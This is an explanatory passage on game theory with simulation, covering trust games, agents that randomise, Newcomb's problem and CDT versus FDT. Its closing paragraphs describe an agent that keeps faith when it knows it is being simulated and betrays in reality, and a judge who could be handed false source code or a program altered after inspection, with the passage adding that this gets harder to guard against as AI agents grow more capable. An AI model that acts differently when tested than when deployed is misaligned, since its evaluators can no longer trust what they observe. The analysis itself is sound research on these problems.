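Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a broad class of games where the only obstacle is lack of trust, simulation that uses few enough resources makes possible an outcome that is better for both sides. In other games, simulation can hurt either side or both.

In one of their examples, two people can start a business that would earn each of them 100. The second would then protect the money with a four-letter password, and the first could try to guess it. Without simulation, the first has almost no chance of guessing it and faces prison if he fails, so he doesn't try and the business goes ahead. If he can easily simulate his partner, he can learn her password and steal the money. She foresees this and refuses to start the business. Both would have been better off if he had been unable to predict her.

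Free prediction can even hurt the judge while helping the other player. In another game, the only equilibrium without simulation gives the judge 2 and the other player 1. Once the judge can simulate, the other player can commit to a different act, knowing that he will see it and adapt. His best response then gives him 1 and her 2, so he would do better if both players knew that he couldn't simulate her.

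### Agents that toss coins

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that simulating the agent reveals exactly what the agent will do, even if the agent decides at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In this paper, the agent has a source of randomness that the judge can't predict, so she learns only how likely the agent is to keep faith.

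Their trust game uses slightly different numbers. Alice and Bob each gain $20,000 if Bob's robot keeps faith. If the robot betrays her, she loses $100,000 and he gains the same amount. Simulating it costs her $2,000. Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always keeps faith. He could replace it with one that keeps faith 99% of the time, since Alice would still trust it after seeing the result. By the same reasoning, he can lower that to 83.3%, where her average gain from trusting it is zero.

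But if she gains nothing by trusting the robot, she can't recover the $2,000 cost of examining it. She therefore won't pay for the simulation, and without it she walks away. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation doesn't make both players better off in any game where the agent sees what the judge has done before acting. The hitchhiker's problem is such a game, since the hitchhiker decides whether to pay after the driver has brought her to the city.

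The same temptation would exist even if prediction used no resources. Suppose the ride costs the driver $200, and he can see exactly how likely a passenger is to pay him $1,000. A selfish driver would accept anyone who was at least 20% likely to pay. A hitchhiker who could make herself pay exactly one time in five would get the ride and pay $200 on average, so the driver would gain nothing.

The earlier predictor who read policies did not have this problem, because every increase in an agent's chance of betrayal made him less likely to fill the box. Alice would do better if, like Nozick's predictor, she refused to reward anyone who chose at random, and if Bob believed she would stick to this rule. But once she has found a robot that is 99% reliable, refusing to deal with it would cost her money, so she now has a commitment problem with the same structure as the hitchhiker's.

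A less drastic response can also protect her. Suppose Alice can trust the robot partially, in a way it can't detect. Each side then gains $10,000 if the robot keeps faith, and the robot can take only $25,000 if it betrays her. Full trust is now her best choice only if the robot is at least 88.2% likely to keep faith. If Bob made it any less reliable, she would switch to partial trust and he would earn less, so he stops at 88.2%. At that level, full trust gains Alice nearly $6,000 on average, which is enough to make a $2,000 simulation worthwhile. In equilibrium, Bob occasionally sends a robot that always betrays, and Alice sometimes relies on partial trust without simulating. If simulation is cheap enough, both are better off.

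### An agent that might be the simulation

A judge who runs the agent's program in enough detail creates a second agent that faces the same choice. This can lead even a causalist to keep faith, because she may be the simulated agent.

Suppose Newcomb's predictor runs a perfect simulation of the agent and fills the opaque box only if the simulation takes just that box. The simulation and the original have the same experiences, so neither can tell which it is. Suppose also that both care about how much money the original ends up with. The agent gives probability *s* to being the simulation. If she is, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the original's box. If she is the original, taking one box costs her $1,000. Holding fixed what the other one does, CDT recommends one box when

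*s* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *s*) × $1,000.

This holds if *s* is above about 0.1%. If she thinks both possibilities are equally likely, she compares an average gain of $500,000 with an average loss of $500. Seeing a full box needn't change her mind if the simulation would see one too. The hitchhiker at the cash machine could reason the same way if the driver had simulated her arrival in the city. If she is in the simulation, paying will cause the driver to rescue the original.

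The argument gives CDT the same answer that FDT reaches in a different way, but it applies to fewer judges. It doesn't apply to a driver who only reads faces, because no second hitchhiker exists. It also doesn't apply to FairBot, which proves what its opponent will do without running the opponent's program. The argument fails if the simulation is selfish, because it gains nothing from a million dollars in someone else's box. It therefore works best when the money goes to a cause that the agent and the simulation both support, like the charity in the memory-pill experiment.

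It also fails if the agent can tell the two situations apart. If she knows she is the original, *s* is zero, and under CDT she again takes both boxes. If she knows she is the simulation, she takes one. The judge therefore sees her keep faith in the simulation, but she betrays him in reality. FDT doesn't prevent this, because his prediction depends only on what she does when she knows she is in a simulation. A policy of keeping faith there and betraying him in reality would get her both the benefit and the extra money.

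Kovařík and colleagues therefore say one limitation of their approach is that the agent must be unable to tell simulation from reality. They expect this to become harder to ensure as situations grow more complicated and AI agents more capable. A judge who can understand the source code has an advantage here, because the code also determines what the program will do outside the test. But he needs to be sure he has the right code, since the other side could give him a false copy or change the program after he has read it.
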